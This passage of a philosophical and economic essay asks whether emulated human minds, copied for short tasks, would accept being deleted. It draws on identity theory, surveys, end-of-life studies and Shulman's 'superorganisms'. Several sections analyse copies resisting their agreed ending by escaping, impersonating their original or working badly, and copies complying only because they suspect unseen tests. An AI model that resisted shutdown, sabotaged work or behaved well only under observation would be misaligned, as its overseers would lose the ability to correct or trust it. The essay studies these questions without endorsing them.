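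Caplan also objects to how flexible Hanson's view is. Hanson told him that it all depends on what you choose to define as you. Caplan asked why, in that case, you shouldn't define yourself as your Y chromosome, or as the human race, and live more or less forever without any technology. Hanson answered that there are limits to what people can choose to identify with. This seems right, but it makes his prediction depend on where those limits are. It isn't obvious that emulations could identify with a copy running at the same time as them sincerely enough to affect how they feel about deletion, as his prediction requires.

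However, Caplan's view would be hard for an emulation to live by. If a copy on a different machine is someone else, every trip over the network is fatal, because the traveler leaves its old hardware behind. An emulation that took this seriously would never travel, and might not let anyone replace its failing computer. One that traveled for work every day would presumably come to believe that it survives each trip.

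An emulation could still think of deletion as death. Chalmers describes "closest-continuer" theories, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. After a trip over the network, there is only one candidate, so the traveler survives. But when a spur and its original are both running, the original is probably the closer continuer, which makes the spur a new person. An emulation that held this theory could travel without worry and still dread finding out that it was the spur.

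### An hour, a year and twenty years

How long the copy has been running matters a lot to Hanson's argument but hardly at all to Caplan's. Suppose the copy branched off from a forty-year-old. After an hour, the memories unique to it cover about one part in 350,000 of its life. After a year, they cover about 2.4 percent. After twenty years, they cover a third and might include a marriage to someone the other copies have never met.

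Caplan holds that a copy that stops after an hour dies as completely as one that stops after twenty years, because each is a person with forty years of memories who wants to go on living and won't. The emulated plumber's arrangement would then be a daily massacre, with 999 people dying every afternoon so that one can have an easy life. Some people may accept that conclusion. But suppose a machine fault leaves an emulation running in the old city for one second after it has arrived in the new one. Caplan's view seems to imply that a person came into existence and died in that second, and that this death was as bad as any other, yet it is hard to imagine emulations mourning it.

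Taken literally, Hanson's description of death implies that even the twenty-year copy doesn't die, since others still remember its first forty years in some detail. The description must be incomplete, because a widow who learned that an old friend remembered her husband's childhood perfectly would not conclude that her husband was still alive. Hanson was writing about a copy that lasted one year, and a reader asked about copies that last five or ten.

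Parfit's view handles the range better because psychological connections can weaken by degrees. It also suggests that copies would drift apart faster than we might expect. Twenty years of experience separate a person of sixty from himself at forty. If two copies branch at forty, then by sixty each has had twenty years of experience the other hasn't, so forty years separate them. They might be less alike than a man and his younger self, and neither would remember anything the other had done since the split. By then, the survival of one would matter to the other, but probably no more than a beloved brother's would.

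The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view of murder supports the same conclusion. Exolymph's *cloning artificial intelligence death* (2016) quotes his suggestion that murder destroys something nobody can recover, even in principle. An operator could replace the hour-old copy almost perfectly, because nearly everything in it exists elsewhere, but could not replace the twenty-year copy without a recent backup. If emulations felt this way, they would be relaxed about ending a spur after an afternoon, uneasy about ending one after a year, and as frightened of losing a copy that had built its own life as we are of dying.

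The relevant time is the time the copy experiences. A very fast spur can experience much more than an hour during one hour of its owner's time, so the owner may still think of it as a one-hour copy long after it has stopped thinking of itself that way.

### Merging, storing and slowing

If ending a copy is bad because its new memories are lost, the owner could try to save them. One of Hanson's readers proposed that an emulation dies only when nobody can merge its copy back into the original. After an hour apart, merging might feel like remembering an errand. After a year, the two copies might have learned different habits and changed their minds about different things. After twenty years, the merged mind would remember two marriages over the same period, and it would probably have to give up much of both lives to have a coherent character.

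Merging would also require much more knowledge than copying does. Hanson assumes that engineers can make only a limited set of useful changes to a brain model. To move an hour of memories from one model into another, they would have to know which of the many small changes to the first model's connections made up those memories, and how to add them to a second model that had been changing in the meantime. In an economy that still lacked this knowledge, a spur could leave notes or a recording, but the original would learn about the spur's morning secondhand, without remembering it.

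Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of experienced time, so an owner could pause and store the spur instead of erasing it, and still free the hardware for another worker. Chalmers compares reviving a preserved brain to waking a person from a long coma, and Caplan would have less to object to than in the other cases, because no second copy takes the spur's place. But if nobody ever restarts the file, the spur is no better off than if it had been deleted. Storage therefore helps the spur only if the owner keeps a promise to restart it, and the owner would have little reason to do so once the work was done.

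A copy could also keep running slowly. In Hanson's account, the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, down to about a millionth of human speed. If an emulation again costs $20,000 a year at human speed, it would cost $20 a year at a thousandth of that speed. A spur with $400 invested at five percent could pay this from the interest indefinitely, and would experience almost nine hours of life each year. It would get no more life per dollar than at human speed.

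Hanson thinks slow retirement would cost very little, but he warns that a retiree would live only as long as the civilization around it stayed stable. This limit is serious because he isn't willing to project the age of emulations much beyond a year or two. In two years, a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed would experience less than eighteen hours, and what would happen after that to the economy running it is unknown.

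The cost of retirement also depends on how many copies retire. The plumber makes 999 spurs a day, or about 365,000 a year. Running a year's worth of retired plumbers at a thousandth of human speed would cost $7.3 million annually, while the hardware for all the plumbing they did that year would have cost only about $1.7 million. At a millionth of human speed, the retired plumbers would cost about $7,300 a year, which the lineage could easily afford, but each of them would live through only about half a minute a year. Lineages that rejected Hanson's view of death would therefore have to accept slow retirement or make less use of spurs. They could choose the cheapest form of retirement, and might be satisfied with it as long as no copy was deleted.

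### What people believe now

Professional philosophers are divided on these questions. The 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 philosophers included a question about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. A little over a third said the person would survive, and 31 percent said the person would die. According to Chalmers, the answers depended strongly on the philosophers' theories of identity. Among those who held a psychological view like Parfit's, 67 percent chose survival and 22 percent death. Among those who thought that a person is a biological organism, 12 percent chose survival and 70 percent death.

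In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers put the same question to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. This time about 35 percent chose survival and 40 percent chose death. The new survey covered more departments and allowed different kinds of answers, so the different result may not mean that anyone had changed their mind. They also asked about uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain. Just over a quarter of those who answered thought the person would survive, and 54 percent thought the person would die.

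If emulations had the same opinions as these philosophers, most would believe that their biological originals were dead. But emulations are unlikely to be a representative sample. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, and most people who consider that suicide won't volunteer. Those who do volunteer will tend to hold views like Parfit's, apart from some who are dying anyway. Neither survey asked about a copy that stops while another carries on, which is harder to accept than teletransportation, so the third of philosophers who accept teletransportation might not all be calm in the spur's position.

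In 2018, Sara Weaver and John Turri reported experiments in which people read stories about duplication and consistently judged that the same person existed in two places at the same time. Many philosophers have assumed that our concept of a person rules this out, but Hanson needs emulations to think it. The participants were judging other people, however, and didn't have to say which of the two they would agree to be if one had to be ended.

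Children seem less willing to believe that a machine can copy a mind than that it can copy a body. In a 2012 study by Bruce Hood, Nathalia Gjersoe and Paul Bloom, five- and six-year-olds watched a machine apparently duplicate a live hamster. The children thought the second hamster was more likely to share the first one's physical features than its memories. They were even less likely to think its memories had been copied if the first hamster had been given a name. An emulation could learn that its copy shares its memories by talking to it about their childhood. But if we start out believing that a machine can't duplicate a mind, an emulation may still feel unique after learning that it isn't.

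### The monastics who denied the self

Parfit found his theory consoling, writing that his own death seemed less bad to him once he stopped thinking of himself as a separate thing that either continues or doesn't. Buddhist philosophers have long taught, similarly, that we fear death because we wrongly believe in a lasting self. *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy* points out that even if such an attitude is rational, whether it gives solace is an empirical question. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested whether it does, studying people who had been taught to deny that the self exists as a central part of their religion.

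The researchers first checked that Tibetan monastics rejected a lasting self. They asked 520 people in five groups to rate how connected they were to their future selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 for completely different to 100 for exactly the same. Americans averaged 78.7 and the 60 monastics averaged 6.1. Every monastic answered 0 for the five-year question. Ninety-five percent of the monastics said they coped with the thought of death by remembering that no self stays the same over time. Only 9 percent of nonreligious Americans said this, and no Christians did.

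Nichols and colleagues then gave 1,585 people a questionnaire about what frightened them in the prospect of dying a year from now. The monastics feared the destruction of the self more than any other group did, although their doctrine says that the self does not exist. On items about this fear, scored from 1 to 7, they averaged 5.74, while the other groups, including lay Tibetans and nonreligious Americans, averaged between 3.04 and 3.63. A group of Buddhist scholars, whom the researchers had asked to answer as a good Buddhist should, averaged 2.23. The monastics' overall scores for fear of death were about the same as those of most other groups.

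In another test, people imagined that they had six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. They could keep it or give it to a stranger with the same illness, whom it might help for longer. Among the monastics, 72 percent said they would keep it even if the stranger would gain more than five years, compared with between 26 and 34 percent of people in the other groups. Most of the monastics gave this answer even though they had said they would have nothing in common with themselves in five years.

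This is evidence against the idea that a theory of identity would calm a spur. The monastics were convinced of their doctrine in the ordinary sense, and had studied it much more seriously than most emulations would study Parfit. Nichols and colleagues suspect that the cause is memory. When we remember our first kiss, it feels like something that happened to us, whatever we believe about the self, and when we imagine our future, it feels like ours in the same way. An emulation would inherit this habit of mind from the scanned brain. A spur might therefore sincerely say that it would go on living in another copy and still be terrified of ending.

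The result doesn't show that the doctrine made anyone more afraid, because monastics differ from lay people in many ways and may simply have spent more time thinking about death. Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics may have lost confidence in a self that passes from one life to the next but kept the instinctive sense of a self within this one, so death would threaten the only self they still felt they had.

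This suggests a difference that may help Hanson's argument. The monastics' doctrine says that there is no self to lose, whereas his emulations would think that the self continues elsewhere. Their view is closer to a belief in life after death, and a spur would have much better evidence for it than any religion offers, because it could call the surviving copy. But the monastics believed in an afterlife as strongly as the other religious groups did, and this didn't remove their fear. The medicine test is also only a rough guide to how a spur would treat its original, because the original is not a stranger to it.

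Meditation might reduce the fear of death even where argument does not. Buddhist philosophers distinguish a taught belief in a self, which reasoning can remove, from an innate grasping at self, which only prolonged meditation can loosen. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators. *Death and Happiness*, an ethnography of Tibetan practice, describes monastics and lay people who use meditation on dying to turn their fear into clarity and even joy. No one has yet given such people the study's questionnaire.

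Ordinary work would give emulations practice at being copied, but no memory of ending. An emulated plumber who has split into a thousand copies every morning for twenty years would remember no harm from it, because each copy remembers only the roughly 7,300 days on which it was the one that carried on. When one of today's 999 spurs, the copies that end when their job is done, reaches that point, it has never experienced stopping, and everything it remembers gives it reason to expect to continue.

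## Whether a copy would keep to an ending agreed before it existed

A spur remembers agreeing to end. Suppose the emulated lawyer consents at nine in the morning to a copy that will draft contracts until five and then stop. A moment later there are two lawyers who both remember consenting, but only one of them will stop at five. Hanson predicted on Overcoming Bias that copies would mostly be fine with ending. That prediction has to hold for the lawyer who will stop, and she may want to get out of the deal as soon as she knows which one she is.

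### The same deal at nine and at five

Suppose the lawyer values the rest of her life at 1,000 points and the fee for a day's extra drafting at 10. She agrees to make the copy because she then expects one continuing life plus one short task, worth 1,010 points in all, rather than one continuing life alone, worth 1,000.

At five minutes to five, the spur considers the same deal. If it stops, the original carries on and collects the fee. If it could keep running, the lineage would lose the fee, but the spur would have a future of its own. Its choice depends on how much of the value of a life it thinks it would lose by stopping while another copy carries on.

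| Share of a life's value the spur thinks it would lose | Loss from stopping | Fee | What the spur would rather do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent (a forgotten day) | 1 | 10 | Stop |
| 1 percent | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 10 percent | 100 | 10 | Keep running |
| 100 percent (death) | 1,000 | 10 | Keep running |

Any of these lawyers could have agreed at nine if she pictured only the evening at home. The share in the first column depends on the emulation's theory of identity, or on its instincts if those are stronger. That share matters more than how much the emulation values its life. A lawyer who valued her life five times as highly, at 5,000 points, would still stop willingly if she thought she would lose 0.1 percent of it, because that is 5 points, which is less than 10. But a copy that put its own survival above every other goal would refuse if it thought it would lose anything.

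The lawyer could avoid much of the conflict by considering at nine that she has an even chance of finding herself the spur. If she thinks stopping would mean losing 10 percent of a life, her expected loss is 50 points, so she turns the work down and no spur is made. Some conflict remains even with this reasoning. If she puts the loss at 1.5 percent, her expected loss in the morning is 7.5 points, so she agrees, but by the afternoon the spur is certain to lose 15 and wants to keep running. Like the people in Broome's sealed-box example, she agreed before she knew who would bear the loss.

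The spur might also keep its word because it remembers giving it. If breaking the promise would feel as bad as losing 50 points, the spur would stop willingly as long as it thought stopping would lose it less than 6 percent of a life. Hanson expects emulations who can veto copies of themselves to feel more ownership of their existence. A spur that remembered having a veto would find it harder to see its situation as something another person had done to it.

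In Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham scans his brain to make Copies of himself for experiments, and five times he wrongly believes he has prepared himself for life inside a computer. The fifth Copy wakes to find that its determination has gone. It realizes that Durham had secretly taken comfort in expecting that he would also remain outside the computer, as "a version with absolutely nothing to fear". The first four Copies ended themselves within fifteen minutes of their own time. The fifth tries to do the same but finds that Durham has disabled the exit.

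Durham's Copies go back on an agreement to keep running, whereas a reluctant spur would go back on an agreement to stop, but the cause is similar. The Copy has Durham's character and knows nothing about the drawbacks that he didn't know beforehand. The only difference is that it no longer expects to be the man outside. In Egan's world, 15 percent of the Copies of old or dying people choose to end, and so does every Copy of a young, healthy person who still has a living body. Egan invented these figures, so they are not evidence about real emulations. But they suggest a reason to be careful about volunteers, since a person with a good life outside may find it hardest to imagine being the copy without it.

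### What people near death will pay

In *The Value of Life Near its End and Terminal Care*, the economists Becker, Murphy and Philipson (2007) explain medical spending in a way that fits the spur's change of mind rather well. They argue that the usual estimates of what a year of life is worth don't apply when someone is about to die, because a dying person has little other use for her money and so gives up very little by spending it on treatment.

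Suppose a woman with $200,000 and no heirs will die within a month, and can spend at most $10,000 in that time on things she enjoys. A treatment costing $190,000 offers her a one-in-50 chance of another year. She may as well buy it, though the price works out at $9.5 million per expected year of life. Now suppose that twenty years earlier an insurer had offered to cover the same treatment, which one customer in ten would eventually need. The policy would have cost her $19,000, for an average gain of about 18 hours of life. The price per expected year is the same, but she would have had two decades to enjoy the $19,000, so she might sensibly have said no.

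Her values needn't change between the two decisions. Becker and colleagues likewise find that some of their conclusions change when they consider the spending in advance, as someone buying insurance does. They stress the importance of hope to dying patients, and argue that a poor quality of life does little to lower the value of life near the end.

The evidence for the model is mixed. Healthcare Economist, a blog, summarizes a 2018 experiment by Barbara Fischer, Harry Telser and Peter Zweifel in which people chose between hypothetical options. Their answers supported four of five predictions drawn from this paper and a follow-up, and the researchers lacked the data on wealth to test the fifth. But among the real patients in *Treatment goals and changes over time in older patients with non-curable cancer*, 7 of 15 in the early phase of their disease put extending life first, compared with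 3 of 14 in the late phase. With so few patients, the difference could easily be chance, but it is the opposite of what a simple reading of the model would suggest.

A healthy spur resembles the woman in the example more closely than most real patients do. It feels well and can think clearly, and any extra time it gained would be good time. But it probably has no savings, and what it could sacrifice belongs partly to its lineage. If it cares about the other copies, they are in effect its heirs, and ruining the lineage's reputation to gain a few more hours would harm others it cares about. A spur that didn't care about them would have no reason to limit what it sacrificed for more time.

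### Escaping or replacing the original

One of Hanson's readers on Overcoming Bias asked whether, if you woke up knowing that someone would shut you off in a year, you would dutifully do your job or spend the time trying to escape or displace your parent copy. This question is harder for Hanson than the complaint that the copy would be sad, since a sad copy might still do the work.

A spur might find it easier to displace the original than to escape. Another reader, discussing a scheme in which one head copy would collect everyone else's memories, pointed out that any complete copy could set itself up as the head. A spur could do the same, because it knows the original's passwords and childhood secrets and could probably convince her husband. If it could persuade the right people that the other lawyer was the spur, it wouldn't need to escape. Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records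 of their copying history and to be able to check whom they are dealing with, which would make this fraud difficult.

Even an unwilling spur wouldn't necessarily try to avoid its agreed ending. Suppose that a whole life is worth 1,000 points, that a spur gives up a fee worth 10 points by trying, and that failure has no other penalty. A spur that saw stopping as the loss of 10 percent of a life would try only if its chance of success were better than one in ten. A spur that saw stopping as death would try if its chance were better than one in a hundred. Guilt about breaking the promise would raise both thresholds, as would any punishment of its lineage. A copy that put its survival above everything else would try however poor the odds were.

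The length of the job matters too. A spur with an hour to live has little time to plan, unless it runs very fast, whereas a copy that lasts a year could make friends, save money and perhaps find a sympathetic lawyer. Hanson's claim that copies would be fine was about copies that last a year, for which the objection is strongest. A spur with no chance of escape could still resist by working badly, or by spending its time on a letter to someone it loved. For an employer who makes thousands of spurs, this kind of resistance may be a bigger problem than the occasional escape.

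### How the will to live changes near death

All this assumes that the spur's attitude stays the same once it knows its position. We can't observe a spur, but we can ask dying people how much they want to live and see how quickly their answers change. Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues did this with cancer patients in palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than cure (*Will to live in the terminally ill*, 1999). Of 585 patients admitted over about eighteen months, 168 were well enough to take part and agreed. Twice a day they marked the strength of their will to live on a 100-millimeter line.

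The median change in patients' ratings was under 10 millimeters, whether the ratings were 12 hours or 30 days apart. But each patient's largest change averaged 33.1 millimeters over 12 hours, 35.8 over a day, 48.8 over a week and 68.0 over 30 days. So a typical patient's will to live was steady on most days, but at some point it rose or fell by about a third of the scale between one rating and the next.

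Those large changes probably exaggerate the instability, because anyone who marks a line dozens of times will sometimes put the mark in an odd place, and the researchers picked out the most extreme pair. But extremes matter to someone who relies on spurs. If a copy's wish to live became overwhelming in just 2 percent of its hours, then on an average day about 20 of the emulated plumber's 999 spurs would reach their deadline in such an hour. The spurs might also all feel that overwhelming wish at the same time, because they start from the same state and have similar afternoons.

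A later study suggests that a strong will to live often survives serious illness. Julião, Antunes and colleagues (2025), in *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases*, asked 107 hospital patients in Portugal and Spain to rate their will to live every day for 30 days. It stayed high in 54 percent of patients, moderate in 17 percent and low in 4 percent. It declined in 22 percent and grew in 3 percent. The patients filled in only about 69 percent of the ratings, and all had specialist care, which may have kept their morale up.

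Dying patients differ from a healthy spur in what causes these changes. Chochinov and colleagues found that depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and sense of well-being best predicted the will to live. According to a commentary on *Will to live in the terminally ill*, anxiety and depression mattered more at first, and breathlessness more as death approached. *Psychological Factors Outweigh Physical in Patients' Will to Live* (PsychiatryOnline, 2005) reports that a later study by Chochinov linked losing the will to live mainly to hopelessness, lost dignity and distress about being a burden.

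A spur started from a rested template would have none of these troubles at first, except perhaps hopelessness, which a spur with no possible future has good reason to feel. Its will to live might therefore be steadier than a patient's, but it would probably also stay strong, because nothing would be wearing it down. I would not expect it to become resigned as some people do after months of illness. The patients most like a healthy spur are probably the 54 percent who wanted to live throughout.

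### Living wills

A living will, or advance directive, is a legal document similar to the lawyer's morning agreement. In it, a person decides while she is well whether doctors should keep her alive in some future illness. The usual worry is that she will judge the illness differently once she has it. People often say they would refuse aggressive treatment if they became severely disabled, then accept it when they do. According to a US government summary of a 2001 study by Lisa Lockhart and colleagues, *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*, some older adults changed their ratings of states of health to "better than death" at a second interview, and their judgments were less stable when more time had passed.

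Reviews seem to disagree about how often people change their end-of-life preferences. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70 percent of preferences stayed the same. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) covered 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of those studies, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once.

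Much of the disagreement may come from how often researchers asked. Among the better studies in the newer review, each additional interview was associated with about seven percentage points more patients changing their minds. We would expect this, since each interview is another chance to record a change. If people have a 10 percent chance of changing between one interview and the next, 10 percent will have changed at least once after two interviews, and 47 percent after seven. Murali and colleagues also counted changes in where people wanted to die. Auriemma and colleagues excluded these changes, which have little to do with whether a spur would stop.

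Patients' preferences also don't always shift toward wanting more life. In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues followed 104 patients whose doctors expected them to live six months or less. About a third changed their preference at least once, in no consistent direction. Auriemma and colleagues found that decisions to refuse treatment were generally more stable than decisions to receive it. This mildly supports Hanson's view, since a spur's agreement to end is closer to refusing treatment than to receiving it.

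Healthy people's answers seem even more stable. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) reports that 86 percent of 85 people aged 65 or over at health centers in Granada, Spain, gave the same answers after 18 months. Most of them were imagining a future illness both times, which is like asking the lawyer at eight and again at nine, when she still expects to go home. They are therefore a weaker match for a healthy spur than their good health suggests. Illness and the death of a relative were among the few things that changed people's answers.

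What matters most is whether people's preferences change between imagining an ending and facing it. The evidence on this is weaker than it first appears, because only nine of Auriemma and colleagues' 24 studies looked at changes in health, and those nine showed no consistent effect on preferences. A living will usually concerns a life that illness has already spoiled, whereas the lawyer is agreeing to give up a good life because another copy will have it. So I think the findings on living wills set a rather generous upper limit on how far an employer could trust a spur's earlier consent alone.

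### Choosing volunteers and testing copies

An employer could try to scan only people whose views seem stable, but it would be hard to identify them by interview. Auriemma and colleagues found more stable preferences among people who had planned ahead for their care. But the newer review found no clear evidence that planning helped, and the studies that added planning sessions between interviews recorded, if anything, more changes in preference. Sincerity isn't enough either. Egan's Durham was sincere every time, and he dismissed what his earlier Copies told him because he thought they had just lost their nerve.

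An employer could learn much more from tests, because it could start copies from the same template it planned to use. If 300 test copies all stopped without trouble, the employer could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent would refuse under the same conditions. No employer can learn this much about a human applicant. But with 999 spurs a day, a refusal rate of 1 percent would mean about ten refusals daily, and the employer would need about 3,000 successful tests to lower that upper limit to one a day. Each test would also have to end a copy, or at least pause one that believed it was ending.

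A test is useful only if the copies can't tell it is one. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality. They would then suspect a test whenever anything unusual happened, which he thinks would make them especially loyal. A spur that noticed an unlocked door might leave it alone because it was probably part of a test. That is good enough for an employer who only wants the work done, but even if a thousand spurs ended without resisting, they might all have wanted to live and complied only because they thought someone was watching.

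The results would also apply only to copies that believe what the test copies believed. In "Lena", a 2021 short story by qntm written as an encyclopedia entry, companies run millions of copies of Miguel Acevedo, the first person whose brain was successfully scanned. The copies cooperate when they wake because they think they are taking part in exciting early research. Operators therefore tell them that only a couple of years have passed. If operators have to reveal the real date, they say that the original Acevedo is happily retired, because the copies become withdrawn and reluctant when they learn that he is dead.

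"Lena" is fiction, but some evidence suggests that consent based on false beliefs is fragile. Murali and colleagues found three studies in which patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their preferences. One copy of Acevedo that worked out the date could likewise change its mind and disrupt an employer's plans, particularly if it found a way to tell the other copies.

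Acevedo's operators assume that a copy will take comfort in its original's good life. One of Hanson's readers joked that the original's job would be to live as well as possible to motivate his clones. But the original's good life could also make a copy resentful. Durham's fifth Copy resents the man who is living in his apartment, spending his money and sleeping with his girlfriend. A spur might enjoy hearing about its original's holiday plans if it thought of her as itself, but if it thought of her as someone else, the plans would remind it of what it was about to lose.

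### Offering the spur something more

The most direct way to reduce a spur's reluctance is to offer to keep it running. A reader on Overcoming Bias argued that an owner with enough power to stop copies from competing could take a share of their earnings and let them carry on. Retiring them to run at a slower speed would cost less. Suppose a spur thinks it would lose 100 points, or 10 percent of a life, by stopping, but only 5 points by retiring. It would willingly give up the afternoon for a fee worth 10 points. However, the spur would have to trust the offer, just as it would have to trust a promise to restart it from storage.

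An employer might save money by offering continuation to only one spur in a hundred, as a prize for good work. To a spur that thinks of stopping as death, that chance is worth 10 points, as much as the fee. Becker and colleagues emphasize hope, which suggests that the spur might value the chance even more and work very hard for it. But hope could also make the ending harder for the 99 that lose, because they will have spent all day competing for a reprieve and thinking about little else, while a spur with no way to survive has nothing to bargain for.

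Employers would also have to be careful about when they offered retirement. If they offered it only to spurs that complained, every spur from the same template would have the same reason to complain. It would be better for the lawyer to settle the terms at nine, asking for whatever she would still accept at 4:55. She would then need very little supervision, but she would cost more than a lawyer who was content to stop for nothing.

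## Whether competition would select minds that accept being ended

A lawyer who demands retirement for her spurs has to charge more than a rival whose spurs accept deletion without it. If clients choose the cheaper lawyer, the rival can fund more copies, which may soon make up most of the profession. Even if every lineage kept its original attitude, most minds would eventually be ones that accept deletion, because the reluctant lineages would stay small. Hanson and Shulman both expect something like this, though they disagree about what sort of mind would be most successful.

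### Evolution at the speed of copying

Hanson (1994) begins with how slowly human values evolve. If children tend to share their parents' values, then values that lead to more surviving descendants should eventually spread. The Hutterites, a religious group in North America, for example, averaged nine children per family for a century. But a few centuries is only about a dozen generations, and the world has changed too fast for values to catch up. Hardly anyone today tries to have as many descendants as possible. A man who did would donate as much as he could to sperm banks, as Bostrom points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004).

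Copying would remove most of the delay. Parents need almost two decades to raise and train a child, who may then reject their beliefs. An emulation could make a copy as soon as hardware was available, and the copy would start work immediately with the same skills and values. Money would then be the main limit on reproduction, and Bostrom thinks such a population could double in days or less.

Much of that money would come from lenders, who could speed up selection by refusing to fund some lineages instead of waiting for them to fail. Hanson expects lenders to look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because those people's copies would be the most likely to repay. Suppose a lender can earn 5 percent safely and recovers nothing from a copy that defaults. If 95 percent of one lineage's copies repay, the lender breaks even by charging them about 10.5 percent interest.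 If only 80 percent of another lineage's copies repay, it has to charge about 31 percent. On a $20,000 loan for hardware, each copy in the second lineage would owe about $4,100 more in interest, which would be hard to pay when wages barely cover running costs.

Hanson concludes that the most common values would soon be those of the few early emulations who were willing to work for the lowest pay and valued life even when it was hard. Evolution would then slow down, because it would depend on how far people's values could drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. He expects the most successful lineages to be those that got the best long-term return on everything they spent, including on leisure, rather than those that copied themselves as often as possible. Lineages that copied themselves just because they liked having copies would grow at first and then run out of money.

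### Valuing life and accepting eviction

Hanson expects evolution to produce minds that cling to life when it is hard, but he also expects it to favor minds that take risks that will probably end them. These predictions seem to contradict each other. For the second, he imagines a venture in which a copy has a small chance of earning a great deal but will probably run out of money and face eviction. Many people would turn it down because they would think of eviction as death. Others would take the risk because they would think of eviction as something like forgetting a party.

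The two predictions are compatible if we distinguish the lineage from the individual copy. Suppose it costs $1,000 to start a copy on a venture that has a one-in-ten chance of paying $15,000 and otherwise pays nothing. A lineage that starts 1,000 such copies on separate ventures spends $1 million and can expect about 100 successes, worth $1.5 million, while a lineage whose members all refuse the risk earns nothing. The first lineage's chance of losing money is well under one in 1,000, though about 900 of its copies will end.

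Now suppose the lineage puts everything it has into one venture with the same odds. The average return is the same, but nine times out of ten the whole lineage is ruined. If it took this gamble three times, its chance of surviving would be one in 1,000. Selection would therefore favor lineages that don't much mind losing a copy but are very careful about risks that all their copies share. Hanson suggests in a footnote that evolution favors values that are roughly logarithmic in the returns to short independent periods. On a logarithmic scale, doubling your wealth counts the same whether you start rich or poor, and losing all of it is infinitely bad.

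When our ancestors died young, they left no further descendants, so a dread of death helped the family line as well as the person. According to Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, our attitudes to risk took shape while people lived by hunting and gathering. An emulation would inherit this dread, even though losing one copy might do almost no harm to its lineage.

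A lineage could easily have low standards for starting a life and few objections to ending one, but it is less clear that a single human mind can combine the two. Someone who wants to keep living through misery might also resist being ended the most. If those traits usually go together, lenders would have to look for rare exceptions. Oesterheld expects strong selection against emulations that refuse to make short-lived copies, but he thinks the survivors would still want at least one copy to live. They might come to care about lineages more than individuals, much as some people care more about saving a species than any particular animal.

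### The economics behind the argument

Hanson took the idea that values evolve toward maximum growth partly from *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990), which he still recommended in *Evolved Preferences* (1997). Hansson and Stuart modeled a population whose size depends on how much people work, save and consume. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximize biological fitness, the population is as large as the environment can sustain, and people follow what economists call the golden rule of saving.

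The golden rule is the rate of saving that gives each generation the highest consumption it can sustain. It lies between two extremes: a farming family that eats its whole harvest leaves its children without seed or tools, and one that saves nearly everything goes hungry in every generation. People who follow the rule act as if a grandchild's well-being mattered as much as their own. An emulation with the same attitude toward later copies might give up its hardware to a copy that would make better use of it. This extends the model, which covers work and saving but not whether a mind would accept being ended.

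The model also fits living people poorly. In *Natural selection and saving*, Collins (2013) notes that people in rich Western countries save well below the golden rule rate, though some Asian countries come closer. He thinks explaining the gap requires other factors, such as risks that affect everyone at once. Humans have had thousands of years to reach the predicted equilibrium, and many of us haven't. Emulations would evolve much faster, but their economy might also change faster, so we shouldn't assume they would ever fully reach it.

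### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman's 2010 paper explains in more detail why accepting deletion would be profitable. The simplest gain comes from starting each task with a fresh spur, so that the employer never pays for tired hours or sleep. If a job requires learning that takes longer than a spur's best hours, the employer can save a new template once the learning is done and use it for the rest of the job.

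Suppose, using invented numbers, that a continuing emulation works ten hours a day and averages 100 units of work an hour, or 1,000 units a day. It spends the other fourteen hours asleep or off duty but still occupies its computer. On an identical computer, an employer runs 24 copies of a template saved at its best, one after another, for an hour each. Each copy reads its instructions for ten minutes, then works for fifty minutes at 120 units an hour before the employer deletes it. Together the copies work for 20 hours and produce 2,400 units, 2.4 times as much as the continuing emulation.

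The advantage of short-lived copies depends on how much each one has to learn before it can start. If reading the instructions took 39 minutes of each hour, the two methods would cost about the same, and if it took longer, the continuing worker would be cheaper. Short-lived copies would therefore be better suited to answering customers' questions than to writing novels, where each new copy would have to learn the story so far.

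Shulman thinks this gain would be a one-time multiplier, and he expects more from training. An employer could train thousands or millions of copies of one emulation in different ways, test them, use the best one as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest to free their hardware. It could also alter the brain software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most of these experiments would damage the copies, and some might make them mentally ill, but a few might help, and the improvements would accumulate. If a technique worked only on the lineage that discovered it, competitors couldn't simply adopt it.

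The same methods could produce copies with known loyalties. An employer could test a template in staged situations, inspect its software, and then stop each copy before its values had time to change. Such copies would trust one another without courts to enforce their agreements. For example, a lineage with a valuable skill could keep the price of its work up by limiting its numbers, without worrying that one member would flood the market with cheap copies.

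Members of a superorganism could accept deletion for different reasons. Some might believe, like Parfit, that they would survive in another copy, while others might believe that they would die but think it worthwhile. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life's projects.

He also gives a reason why selfish emulations might choose to become more loyal. Suppose A is about to split into B and C, and cares equally about both because both will be her future selves. If B and C each cared only about themselves, B would take 1 point for herself even if C lost 10, which A would count as a net loss of 9. So before she splits, A has a selfish reason to train herself to care about her future copies in the way they will need to care about each other.

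Shulman concludes that superorganisms would overwhelmingly dominate an unregulated market, because even a modest advantage would let them price out emulations that insisted on staying alive. A government could ban them, but if economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed them might soon be far richer and better armed than one that banned them.

### How a small advantage compounds

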